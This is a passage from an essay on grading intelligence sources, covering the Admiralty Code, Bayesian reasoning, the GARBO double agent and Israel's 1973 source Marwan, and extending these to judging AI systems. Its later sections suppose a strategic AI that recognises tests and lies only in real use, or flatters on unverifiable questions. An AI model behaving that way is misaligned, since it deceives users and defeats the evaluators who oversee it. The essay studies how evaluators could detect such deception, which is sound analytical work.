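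In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's model answers. The officers' letter grades differed from the model answers about one time in seven, and their number grades about half the time. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not improve their grading.

Samet studied the people who read the grades. He had 37 army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers do the same written exercises twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so his results may make readers of the grades look more consistent than they are.

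In one exercise the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the reports otherwise differed only in their grades, for example A3 and C1. Across 100 such choices, the captains chose the report with the better number about three-quarters of the time. In another exercise they estimated the chance that a report with a given grade was true. Their estimates averaged 96% for A1, 81% for B2, 60% for C3 and 14% for E5. The number mattered more than the letter when the two conflicted, with E1 averaging 75% and A5 averaging 38%.

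The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades but not on what probability each one implied. One captain gave a report from a "fairly reliable" source a 40% chance of being true, while another gave it 80%. Estimates for "possibly true" varied just as widely. An officer who writes C3 and an analyst who reads it may therefore have very different probabilities in mind without noticing. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice between two reports also conflicted with the probabilities he had given elsewhere or was not supported by them.

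Samet also asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades. Ten of them answered as if the two grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected the missing grade to match the remaining one, so that a report from a C source would most likely be a 3. Samet counts this against the code, because the army manual called for independent ratings, but the 27 were not necessarily wrong. A grader can judge two things separately and still find that they usually go together, as height and weight do. However, 24 of the captains said they could not make the two judgments independently, which is more worrying. Twenty-one wanted a single scale, and Samet suggested replacing both grades with one figure for the likelihood that the report is true.

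More recent experiments have tested whether conflicting grades confuse people. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, had analysts judge the same codes twice, and reported that their answers were less stable for conflicting codes such as A5 and E1 than for consistent ones such as A1 and E5. A later pair of experiments has cast doubt on this result. In these, 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with a given code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers had noticed that the earlier scoring formula favoured extreme answers, which A1 and E5 attract. When they used a new formula, the effect disappeared in both their own data and the 2023 data. They then compared codes that all attract middling answers,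 with mixed results. Analysts' answers were more stable for C3 than for E1, but not clearly more stable than for A5.

The same experiments showed more firmly that the wording of the question affected analysts' judgments. Analysts gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when asked how accurate the information was, but gave more weight to the letter when asked how trustworthy it was. In both cases they were supposed to be judging the report, not its source. The word "credible" had left room for the same confusion in the estimate on Iraq. Members of the public, few of whom had seen the code before, responded much as the analysts did.

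Grades can also change after an analyst has reached a conclusion. In two other studies, analysts received new information about how reliable their sources were. A comparison of the two studies suggests that analysts revise their judgments less when they have many reports to consider, as they usually do.

All these experiments measured how consistently people use grades or respond to them. None compared analysts who see grades with analysts who do not, so they cannot show whether the code helps anyone believe fewer false reports or reject fewer true ones.

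### Turning two grades into one probability

The captains had to combine the two grades by instinct because the code has no rule for doing so. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker makes this his main criticism in *From Unreliable Sources*. The code lists two values and never combines them, so a reader cannot tell whether B3 is better or worse than C2. (Samet's captains preferred C2, by 74% to 67%.)

Tucker's remedy is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In his reading, information credibility corresponds to the prior, which is how probable the claim was before the report came in. Source reliability corresponds to the likelihood, which is how probable the report is if the claim is true. The rule is

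P(claim, given the report) = P(report, if the claim is true) × P(claim) ÷ P(report),

where P(report) is the probability that the source would make this report whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has moved missiles to its border. A source then reports that it has. The analyst believes the source would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. In 100 such situations, the missiles would have moved in 10, and the source would report 8 of those moves. The source would also report a move in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 reports would be true, so the probability that this one is true is 8/26, or about 31%. The report has roughly tripled the probability, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

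The result depends heavily on the prior. For the same source, a prior of 50% gives a result of 80%, while a prior of 1% gives about 4%.

This is a problem for the letter grades, which depend on how often a source's past reports proved true. If the source in the example reported only on questions where the odds were even beforehand, 80% of his reports would prove true and he would earn a B. If he reported only on claims with a prior of 10%, fewer than a third would prove true and he would look like a D. His ability to tell true from false would be the same in both cases, as would his likelihood ratio, which is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or four.

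When a claim is surprising, the source's false alarms matter far more than the moves he misses. If he never missed a real move, the 31% would rise only to 36%. If he still missed some moves but raised false alarms 2% of the time instead of 20%, the figure would rise to 82%.

Tucker accepts that a human source has seldom made enough similar reports for anyone to calculate a meaningful frequency, so he treats these probabilities as judgments, like the betting odds a person would consider fair. A small change in one judgment can change the answer a great deal. If the analyst had guessed a false-alarm rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the answer would have been 47%. But an analyst who acts on a B3 is making the same guesses without writing them down. If the guesses are written down, a colleague can at least dispute one of them, and both people can find out later who was closer.

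Tucker is less convincing about Iraq. He cites the mobile laboratories as a case in which analysts trusted a source, Curveball, without asking how plausible his claim was beforehand. But the analysts had found such laboratories plausible from the start, and their mistake was to overestimate how much Curveball's word added.

Samet's single figure would also cause trouble if the collector calculated it. An analyst who receives "31%" cannot tell how much of it comes from the source and how much from the collector's own prior. If the analyst adds background knowledge that the collector has already used, the analyst counts that knowledge twice. The collector would do better to pass on the likelihood ratio of four and leave the prior to the analyst, who has the other evidence.

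### Chains of hearsay

These calculations assume that the source speaks directly to the collector. When information passes through several people, Tucker multiplies the reliabilities of the steps, as in the earlier example of a technician who repeats a friend's story. Five steps that each preserve 90% of the information together preserve only 59%.

For a yes-or-no claim, the loss can be measured as a fall in the likelihood ratio. Suppose an intermediary passes on the answer from the source in the missile example, but reverses it one time in ten. The probability that the collector hears "yes" is now 0.74 if the missiles have moved (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 0.26 if they have not. The likelihood ratio falls from four to less than three, and the analyst's estimate after hearing "yes" falls from 31% to 24%. A second intermediary of the same quality lowers it to 20%. The analyst started at 10%,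 so the two intermediaries have removed about half of the increase that the source's direct answer would have produced, even though each was right nine times in ten.

The Admiralty Code does not account for this. Irwin and Mandel, whose 2019 critique Tucker draws on, object that NATO's definitions do not distinguish a source who saw something from one who heard about it. American analysts also could not have learned about errors in summary or translation from a letter grade for Curveball himself.

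### American rules on sources and confidence

American analysts must also describe their sources in words. After the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that called for standards of analysis. In response, the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The first of its nine standards requires analysts to describe their data and methods as well as their sources. Others require them to explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions, consider alternatives, and say when a judgment has changed.

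Under a companion directive, 206, analysts must cite the reporting they use and briefly describe anything that affects a source's quality. The directives also encourage a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, including which sources matter most to the main judgments. Such a summary would have shown how much the 2002 estimate on Iraq relied on Curveball.

Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. Confidence is rated high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction is useful because a coin toss and a foreign leader's next decision may both be fifty-fifty, but one good report could completely change the estimate for the decision, unlike the coin's odds, which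 are fixed. The two measures are not fully independent. An analyst who puts an event at 99% cannot also have low confidence in that judgment, and experiments have found that both analysts and laypeople treat the two as related.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether different people who apply Directive 203 to the same report reach the same verdict. They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, and trained them for two hours on the official rating scale. The raters then scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention. It was 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Dropping one standard, on the use of charts and images,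 raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

Some raters complained that the scale rewarded appearances. One had seen a report score very well without addressing the question. Another pointed out that a writer who stated a probability without explaining it could score "fair", while one who gave a wrong explanation lost marks.

The raters were not intelligence officers, and the invented problems came with all the information needed to solve them. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a related paper, defends such problems as a first step because their answers can be judged against a standard. Real reports would probably be harder to rate. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report, and note that the official procedure already uses more than one. They averaged scores that the raters gave separately, and leave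 open whether discussion among the raters would work as well.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that intelligence organisations have used, none of which he finds perfect: whether the analysis met the standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. If a claim can't be checked, only the first test can be applied before the decision. An AI system can also pass that test most easily without being right, because it can write clear source descriptions, caveats and alternative explanations for a wrong answer as well as for a correct one.

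### Grading an AI system

A letter grade for an AI system would have to apply to one subject and one version of the model. A human source usually reports on a few subjects related to his job, but people ask the same AI system to translate intercepts, identify vehicles and predict what a foreign president will do. Accurate translations wouldn't justify giving it a B for predictions. A new version of the model would start again at F until someone had tested it.

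Within those limits, evaluators could measure an AI system's reliability far better than any spy's. They could give it 1,000 claims they know to be true and 1,000 they know to be false, and count how often it asserts each kind. Those counts would supply both of the figures Bayes' rule needs, which are mostly guesses for a human source. The figures would apply only to claims that resemble those in the test.

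The number grade fails where superhuman advice would be most valuable. When a claim goes beyond what human experts know, they have nothing to compare it with, so they grade it 6. If it contradicts what they believe, they grade it 5. Britain's rocket expert would have had to give a 5 to an accurate description of the V-2. Because the grade measures agreement with what the graders believe, it is useful when they know the subject better than the source does but misleading when they know less.

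Grading such a claim 6 is honest, but it does not help the person who has to act. Samet left F and 6 out of his probability exercises because no figure could go with them, but a decision-maker given those grades must still start from some prior, however rough. If people give a claim a 1% chance before they ask, an AI system must be about 99 times as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false just to bring them to even odds. A system that asserted even 2% of such claims when they were false could not do that, even if it asserted every true one. To accept a true but astonishing answer, people need either evidence of a very low false-alarm rate on questions of that kind or a good reason to think their own prior was worth little.

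The rules on sourcing are easier to extend to AI. Directive 203 already covers methods as well as sources, so an analyst who relies on an AI system's output should describe how good that output is likely to be. Labelling it "AI-generated" would not be enough, because the label covers two very different uses. If the system translated or summarised a human source's report, it is a link in a chain of hearsay, and the reader needs the original source's grade and the system's error rate at that task. If the system reached the judgment itself, it is the source, and the reader needs its record on similar questions.

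One proposed replacement for the Admiralty Code would rate sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and their content as true, indeterminate or false. The scale for sources would suit AI systems better than a single letter for reliability, because it separates mistakes from deception. Greater capability may reduce a model's mistakes, but it doesn't make a deceptive model honest. The scale is difficult to use because someone has to determine which label fits the source.

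An analyst could use the kind of log that O'Neil and colleagues recommend to write a label for the reader. For the minister who wants to know whether a rival will back down in the strait, the label might read: "Judgment by an AI model, version of 3 May. Correct on 41 of 50 earlier questions about ship movements; no checked record on leaders' intentions. Same answer in 18 of 20 separate sessions. No independent confirmation." This is longer than B6, but it lets her see that the system's good record is on a different kind of question from hers.

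## What a good track record shows

Every letter from A to E on NATO's scale describes a source's past performance. Intelligence services rely on past accuracy because it is often the only thing they can measure about a source. A collector may never learn why a technician talks to him, but he can find out whether the missile tests the technician reported last year took place.

A track record covers only claims that somebody could check, and a deceiver can build a good one by telling the truth until a lie is worth more to him than his reputation. Judging an important claim only by the source's earlier reports of similar importance seldom helps, because there are usually too few of them, as *From Unreliable Sources* notes.

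### How much do twenty correct reports prove?

Suppose an analyst is sure that a source knows his subject but not that he is honest. An honest source always tries to report the truth. A strategic source tells the truth while that serves him or his controllers, and lies when a lie would pay. Let r be the chance that an honest source is right on the matters the analyst can check, and t the chance that a strategic source is right on them. Under Bayes' rule, each correct report multiplies the odds that the source is honest by the likelihood ratio r/t. If the reports are independent of each other, then after n correct ones

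odds of honesty = prior odds × (r/t)ⁿ.

The analyst might start with odds of 9 to 1 that the source is honest. An honest source would be right 90% of the time, and a strategic one 80% of the time, because he occasionally lies. Each correct report then multiplies the odds by 1.125, and twenty of them raise the odds to about 95 to 1. But if the strategic source is also right 90% of the time, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many correct reports the analyst receives.

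Real records also contain mistakes. Each wrong report multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/(1 − t), which in the first example is 0.1/0.2, or one half. An honest source would typically get 18 of 20 reports right, and that record would bring the odds to only 19 to 1.

A strategic source can be more accurate than an honest one, because the people who control him can look up the answers. If each of his reports has a 95% chance of being correct, twenty correct reports in a row lower the odds of honesty from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions has only a 50% chance of being correct each time, so five correct reports raise the odds that a source is honest rather than guessing from 9 to 1 to 170 to 1. A track record is therefore a good way to expose people who don't know the answer, but a poor way to expose those who know it and choose when to tell it.

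### How GARBO earned his record

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, turned German spies in Britain into double agents. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman took part and wrote the official report in 1945. In the published version, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), he claims that MI5 "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in Britain from the fall of France until the Allies returned there.

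The most successful of the double agents had never been a genuine German spy. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, approached British officials three times in 1941, and each time they turned him away. He then convinced German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports that he pretended to be sending from London, using a guidebook, reference works and a few magazines. He told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and they apparently didn't find this odd.

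In *Operation Fortitude*, a US Air Force staff college paper that draws on the main histories, Tavares (2001) counts 39 of these invented reports in nine months. One described a nonexistent convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, which German submarines prepared to intercept. Pujol's wife Araceli delivered some of his early messages and, according to the National Archives' *Garbo*, made the contact with an American naval attaché that eventually brought him to the attention of British intelligence. By then the Germans trusted him completely because of a record they had hardly checked, although he had never set foot in the country he was reporting on.

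Pujol reached London in April 1942, and MI5 gave him the codename GARBO. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, eventually invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. They wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words.

His reports now had to contain a good deal of truth. Masterman explains that "a long period of truthful reporting is usually a necessary preliminary" to a successful lie. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee met every week to decide which facts the double agents could give away. An agent could not ignore a question he was clearly able to answer, but his answer must not do more damage than his later work was likely to make up for. Building up an agent took months and often years. Even so, Masterman says that the damage was usually small, and that MI5 established many agents without giving away anything especially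 secret.

MI5 sometimes limited the harm of giving the Germans valuable information by sending it too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, GARBO wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde painted in Mediterranean camouflage. This was true, and the letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure that it arrived after them. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his latest reports were "magnificent".

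The British also knew how well the method was working, because they could read the coded radio messages in which German officers passed on and assessed the agents' reports. They could then repeat what the Germans believed and let an agent disown what the Germans doubted.

### The message of 9 June 1944

By 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further north-east, in the Pas de Calais. They invented an army group under General George Patton, supposedly based in south-east England, and faked its radio traffic. GARBO and other double agents sent the Germans reports on its units.

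The landings began on 6 June. The Allied commander had agreed to let GARBO warn the Germans a few hours earlier, too late for them to move troops. MI5 says that the German radio operator missed the 3 a.m. appointment. According to Tavares, Madrid did receive the message but didn't forward it until 6:08. In either case the delay was the Germans' fault, and GARBO reproached them: "I cannot accept excuses or negligence."

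Three days later he sent the lie MI5 had been preparing for. (Tavares puts it just before midnight on 8 June.) GARBO claimed to have conferred with his agents and reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the landings. The real number was about 50. He pointed out that no unit of Patton's army group had gone to Normandy, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion before an attack on the Pas de Calais. Hitler had a copy by ten in the evening of 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning he had cancelled the orders sending the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy.

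Masterman writes that the Germans kept about seven divisions in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight when he would have expected them to join the battle. MI5 says two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waited there through July and August.

GARBO was only part of the reason the deception worked. Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais the most likely place for an invasion. Fake radio traffic supported the story, and a German agent in Stockholm, whom MI5 did not control, happened to reach the same conclusion. Masterman declined to judge how much the double agents had contributed compared with other channels. The Germans might have doubted GARBO more if his claim had surprised them. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites a review of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, 79% of which exploited something the victim already believed.

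### How the Germans kept score

On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that GARBO's reports of the past week had been "confirmed without exception". That could not have included his central claim, which was about an attack that had not happened. By questioning prisoners, the Germans could check whether the units that GARBO and the other agents had reported in England were the ones now arriving in France. The British had in effect chosen which claims the Germans could check, and those claims were accurate. Masterman says that this accuracy made the Germans equally confident in reports on the units still in England, many of which did not exist.

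The attack on the Pas de Calais never came, but GARBO's reputation survived, and on 29 July the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. They seem to have concluded that the Allies had meant to attack there but changed their minds because Normandy had gone so well. Evaluators can always explain away a wrong claim about someone's intentions in this way unless they decide beforehand what would count as a failure.

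Another double agent, BRONX, got away with a failed prediction. In May 1944 she telegraphed her bank in Lisbon for £50 to pay her dentist, which was code for a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No landing took place there, but in March 1945 the Germans asked her to use the same sort of code to warn them of the next attack.

GARBO's sub-agents also protected his record. If the Germans found that a report was false, he could blame and drop the sub-agent who had supplied it. An evaluator who wanted an accurate score would have counted every error against GARBO, because he had chosen his sources.

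The German officers who could have kept such a score had reasons not to. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes a passage about German military intelligence officials who lived comfortably in neutral cities such as Lisbon and Madrid, and who felt they justified their posts as long as they sent in information of some kind. If GARBO's handlers had exposed him, they would have lost their best source. Germans who already trusted an agent were also hard to dissuade. Heuer recounts that the British once tried to discredit one of their own double agents to make others look better, but the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

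GARBO's handlers could have given more weight to reports that hurt Britain. A controlled agent can report the location of a barracks as accurately as an honest one, but his controllers will rarely let him give a timely warning of a landing. If an honest spy had a 30% chance of giving such a warning and a controlled one had a 1% chance, one timely warning would multiply the odds of honesty by 30, nearly three times the effect of all twenty routine reports in the earlier example. Each landing without a timely warning would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. North Africa and Normandy together should therefore have halved the odds that GARBO was honest, but both raised his standing.

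This test can fail, because controllers may give away something valuable to win something greater. Masterman thought that the bigger the prize, the more they must be ready to stake. He describes how a naval officer would want to use an agent at once to save a ship, while MI5 would want to hold him back for the greatest possible benefit. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats double agents as one of several resources a government can use to achieve surprise. Its model implies that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. A source's good behaviour on small matters is a poor guide to how the source will behave then.

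Suspicion can also lead to mistakes. Heuer reports ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fabricated and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Ten cases are too few for a general rule, but these recipients judged only one correctly, when random guessing would have got about five right. An evaluator who learns from GARBO to distrust every accurate source will reject honest ones too, a danger Israel faced with its Egyptian source Ashraf Marwan in 1973.

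### Scoring an AI system

An AI system can answer more questions in a day than GARBO did in the whole war. Whether a longer record helps depends on the gap between r and t. In the table, the starting odds that a system is honest are 9 to 1, and the system gets 90% of its answers right, as an honest one would.

| Accuracy of a strategic system on the test (t) | After 20 answers | After 1,000 answers | After 10,000 answers |
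|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19 to 1 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 0.89 | 9 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 1,700 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The figures assume that the answers are independent. A thousand versions of one question amount to far less evidence than a thousand different questions.

Forecasting contests provide some of the best records, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so an AI system cannot have memorised them. Organisers can also score how confident a forecaster was. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect a score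 of 0.16 if she says 80%, and 0.20 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

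An official who isn't a professional forecaster now has good reason to take such a system's forecasts seriously. But contest questions must have a clear outcome within a reasonable time, and the minister's question about the strait may never have one. Even if she sends the ships and the rival backs down, she will not know whether the ships were the reason. Also, a team of ten bots achieved the tie, and her adviser may be only one of those bots, or not one of them at all.

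It is much less clear whether a system that does well on checkable questions also judges open-ended ones well. Direct evidence is scarce, because open-ended questions have no answer key. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but this is the three researchers' assessment, not a measurement.

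Even when answers can be checked, accuracy on some questions does not always carry over to others. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted as right only if they answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

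How a system got its good score also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models then did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas had a broader effect, cutting its own misbehaviour in a quite different set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. An evaluator who saw only the final test scores could not have told which kind of training produced them.

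Scorers can also be wrong, which matters more as systems improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. They first marked several of those answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Without a second check, the model would have lost marks on questions it had answered better than its examiners.

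### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). A strategic system with this ability could answer truthfully in every test and lie only in real use. Its t would then equal r, which would put it in the bottom row of the table, where no number of answers helps.

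A system's failure to recognize every test helps the evaluator only if the system lies often. Suppose a strategic system recognizes nine tests in ten and gives a false answer to every question it thinks is real. Its t falls to 0.81, and a few hundred questions would expose it. If it lies on only one in a hundred of the questions it thinks are real, t is 0.8991, and a thousand answers barely change the 9 to 1 odds. A system that waited to lie until one important question came up would be even harder to catch.

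The same pattern can arise without any plan by the system. If training rewards correct answers where people can check and agreeable answers where they can't, it may produce a system that is accurate on checkable questions and flattering on the rest. The ratings work rather like the German messages that the British decoded, since they give feedback on what the evaluators believe. The system's record on checkable questions would look just like an honest system's.

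Evaluators can respond by picking past consultations at random and scoring the answers once the facts are known, so that a system has no separate test to recognise. They can also give extra weight to unwelcome truths, the nearest equivalent to a spy's timely warning. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief before asking a question. An honest system might correct it 90% of the time, and one that aims to please only 30%. Each correction then triples the odds that the system is honest, and three corrections are stronger evidence than the twenty ordinary answers that began this calculation. But a strategic system could also learn to correct people on small matters, and neither method works for questions whose answers never become known.

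### Why a new version needs a new record

After a feigned arrest in 1944, GARBO (Juan Pujol) handed over his network to his deputy, an invented Venezuelan known as Agent No. 3. In the last months of the case, Pujol no longer took part, and MI5 officers communicated with the Germans directly, in English, from a transmitter in their own office. The Germans came to regard the deputy as an able substitute, so GARBO's track record passed to different people.

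Something similar happens when a provider retrains an AI system and keeps its name, since retraining can change both r and t. Suppose the old version's record puts the odds of honesty at 95 to 1, and there is a 10% chance that retraining has made an honest system strategic. The odds for the new version are then about 8 to 1, which is lower than before the first report. If users discount the old version's mistakes because the provider says the new version no longer makes them, they should also discount its successes. Otherwise the new version gets credit for the old successes without blame for the old mistakes, much as GARBO kept his credit by blaming his sub-agents.

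Evaluators can test a new version of an AI system on a large set of questions within hours, though they need fresh questions because developers may have trained it on the old ones. Forecasts about the world take longer to score. The questions in Wilson's summer comparison opened in May, and the results appeared in December. If a provider releases a new version every few months, users may learn how well a version forecast only after the provider has replaced it.

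## Israel in 1973: a true source and a wrong estimate

The Germans believed GARBO's lie because of his record. In 1973 Israel had a source with an equally impressive record, but its analysts made the different mistake of keeping a theory they had built on documents he supplied in 1971 after his later reports contradicted it. On 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, and Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Israel recovered and won after 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

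### The president's son-in-law

Ashraf Marwan was a son-in-law of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. In 1970 he approached the Israeli embassy in London and offered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Nasser died that September, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, made Marwan a close adviser.

Marwan spied mostly for money and ego, according to Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist and former Israeli intelligence analyst who wrote a book about him. Bar-Joseph told Smith in *Uri Bar-Joseph on the Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel* that Nasser would not let his relatives enrich themselves, and Marwan wanted to live like a playboy. Marwan gave Israel Egypt's war plans, details of its arms deals and records of Sadat's talks with Soviet leaders. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, often met him in person and called him the best source the agency had ever had.

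A former military intelligence analyst, in an article for the Israeli organisation ICGS, says some of these papers explained why Egypt was not yet ready to fight. In 1971 Egypt's leaders believed they could not go to war until the Soviet Union sent them long-range aircraft to strike Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing deep inside Egypt. Israeli military intelligence turned this into a rule that became known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, defined it as the view that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to paralyse Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

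The conception was a reasonable reading of authentic documents, but it depended on Egypt's aims. An army advancing deep into Sinai would need protection from enemy aircraft all the way, while one that stopped about 10 kilometres past the canal could stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. In 1972 Sadat chose this smaller kind of war, hoping it would force Israel to negotiate, so he no longer needed to wait for the bombers.

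*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a study of Israeli government and general staff records, argues that even under the rule, Israel could no longer dismiss an attack after April 1973, when Egypt met the air-power condition by receiving Mirage jets from Libya and Hunters from Iraq. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. By late September, military intelligence was again explaining why Egypt would not attack.

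### What Marwan reported next

Sources disagree about whether Marwan told Israel that Sadat's aims had changed. *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy*, Riedel's review of Bar-Joseph's book, says that in 1972 Marwan reported the plan for a limited war. The ICGS paper denies this, citing the officer who ran the military desk in the Egyptian branch at the time, who said that the branch did not know of the new plan.

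Minutes from 1 December 1972 partly support both sides. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zamir told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Sadat's army would not engage in big campaigns but that "he will make a small war". But Zamir also said he expected local harassment along the canal, much as the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, did. So Meir and her advisers had heard that a small war was possible, but the minutes do not establish that they had seen a plan for one.

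More importantly, both camps agree that from June 1972 Marwan repeatedly reported that Egypt intended to attack, and that in September 1973 he gave the end of that year as the date. Egypt was still waiting for the Soviet weapons it had asked for, so if Sadat was seriously considering any of the dates Marwan reported, he was no longer following the rule that Israeli analysts had drawn from Marwan's earlier papers.

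The way Israel distributed his reports made this contradiction hard to notice. To protect him, Zamir and Zeira gave the full reports only to Meir's inner circle. Analysts received extracts, sorted by subject, that did not identify the source. An analyst who read an extract about a planned crossing could not easily tell that it came from the man whose documents had persuaded the department that Egypt would wait. Meir's circle knew who he was, but they depended on the analysts to judge Egypt's military plans.

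The secrecy had a good purpose. So few Egyptians knew what Marwan knew that a leak could have identified him and got him killed. Marking each extract with a permanent code number for its source would have increased the risk somewhat, but analysts could then have compared what one source said in 1971 with what he said in 1973.

### How much should a false alarm count?

By the autumn of 1973 Marwan had twice warned of a war that did not happen. The first warning came in late 1972, when Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal "close to zero". Meir was less sure and told her ministers, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

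The second warning came in the spring. In the usual account, Israel called up some of its reserves at great expense, no war followed, and Zeira, who had opposed the alarm almost alone, looked wiser than his colleagues. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes much of this, finding that the leaders did not think war was imminent and called up the reserves for an Independence Day parade. The warning still seems to have damaged Marwan's standing. According to Bar-Joseph, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan stopped giving much weight to Marwan's reports.

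Zeira gained more credit than he deserved. War is rare, so someone who always predicts peace will be right nearly every month but will miss every attack. Marwan probably lost too much credit for two false alarms in about 34 months of supplying information, or one every 17 months. If he would have warned of a real attack 90% of the time, a warning from him was about 15 times as likely in a month when an attack was coming as in a month when it was not. For an analyst who had seen the armies gathering and put the chance of war at 20%, a warning from Marwan should have raised it to 79%.

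The ICGS paper describes a longer series of shifting dates. If Marwan had raised six false alarms, the likelihood ratio would fall to about five and the probability of war to 56%. That is much less impressive, but few governments would leave their reserves at home if they thought war was more likely than not.

A warning can also be accurate when the source gives it but not come true because the leader changes his mind. Israel later received news that Sadat had postponed his December 1972 plan, so the warning about it may have been true. Analysts should accept this excuse only when they have evidence that the plan changed, which GARBO's German handlers lacked.

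### The listening devices

Israel's leaders thought they had a second safeguard, the "special means of collection". The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises Bar-Joseph's research on these still-secret battery-powered devices, which Israel had reportedly attached to phone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. They could pick up calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Zeira later told the Agranat Commission that they were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong.

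A few months before the war, Egypt accidentally got hold of one device. To avoid losing the others, Israel restricted their use, and only Zeira could authorise it. Officers begged him to switch them on when the Egyptian army began a large exercise on 1 October. Bar-Joseph says he refused until the morning of the war, though others think he ran them for a few hours earlier that week. Dayan and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing alarming. Abraham Rabinovich, a journalist who wrote a history of the war, says Zeira had told them so.

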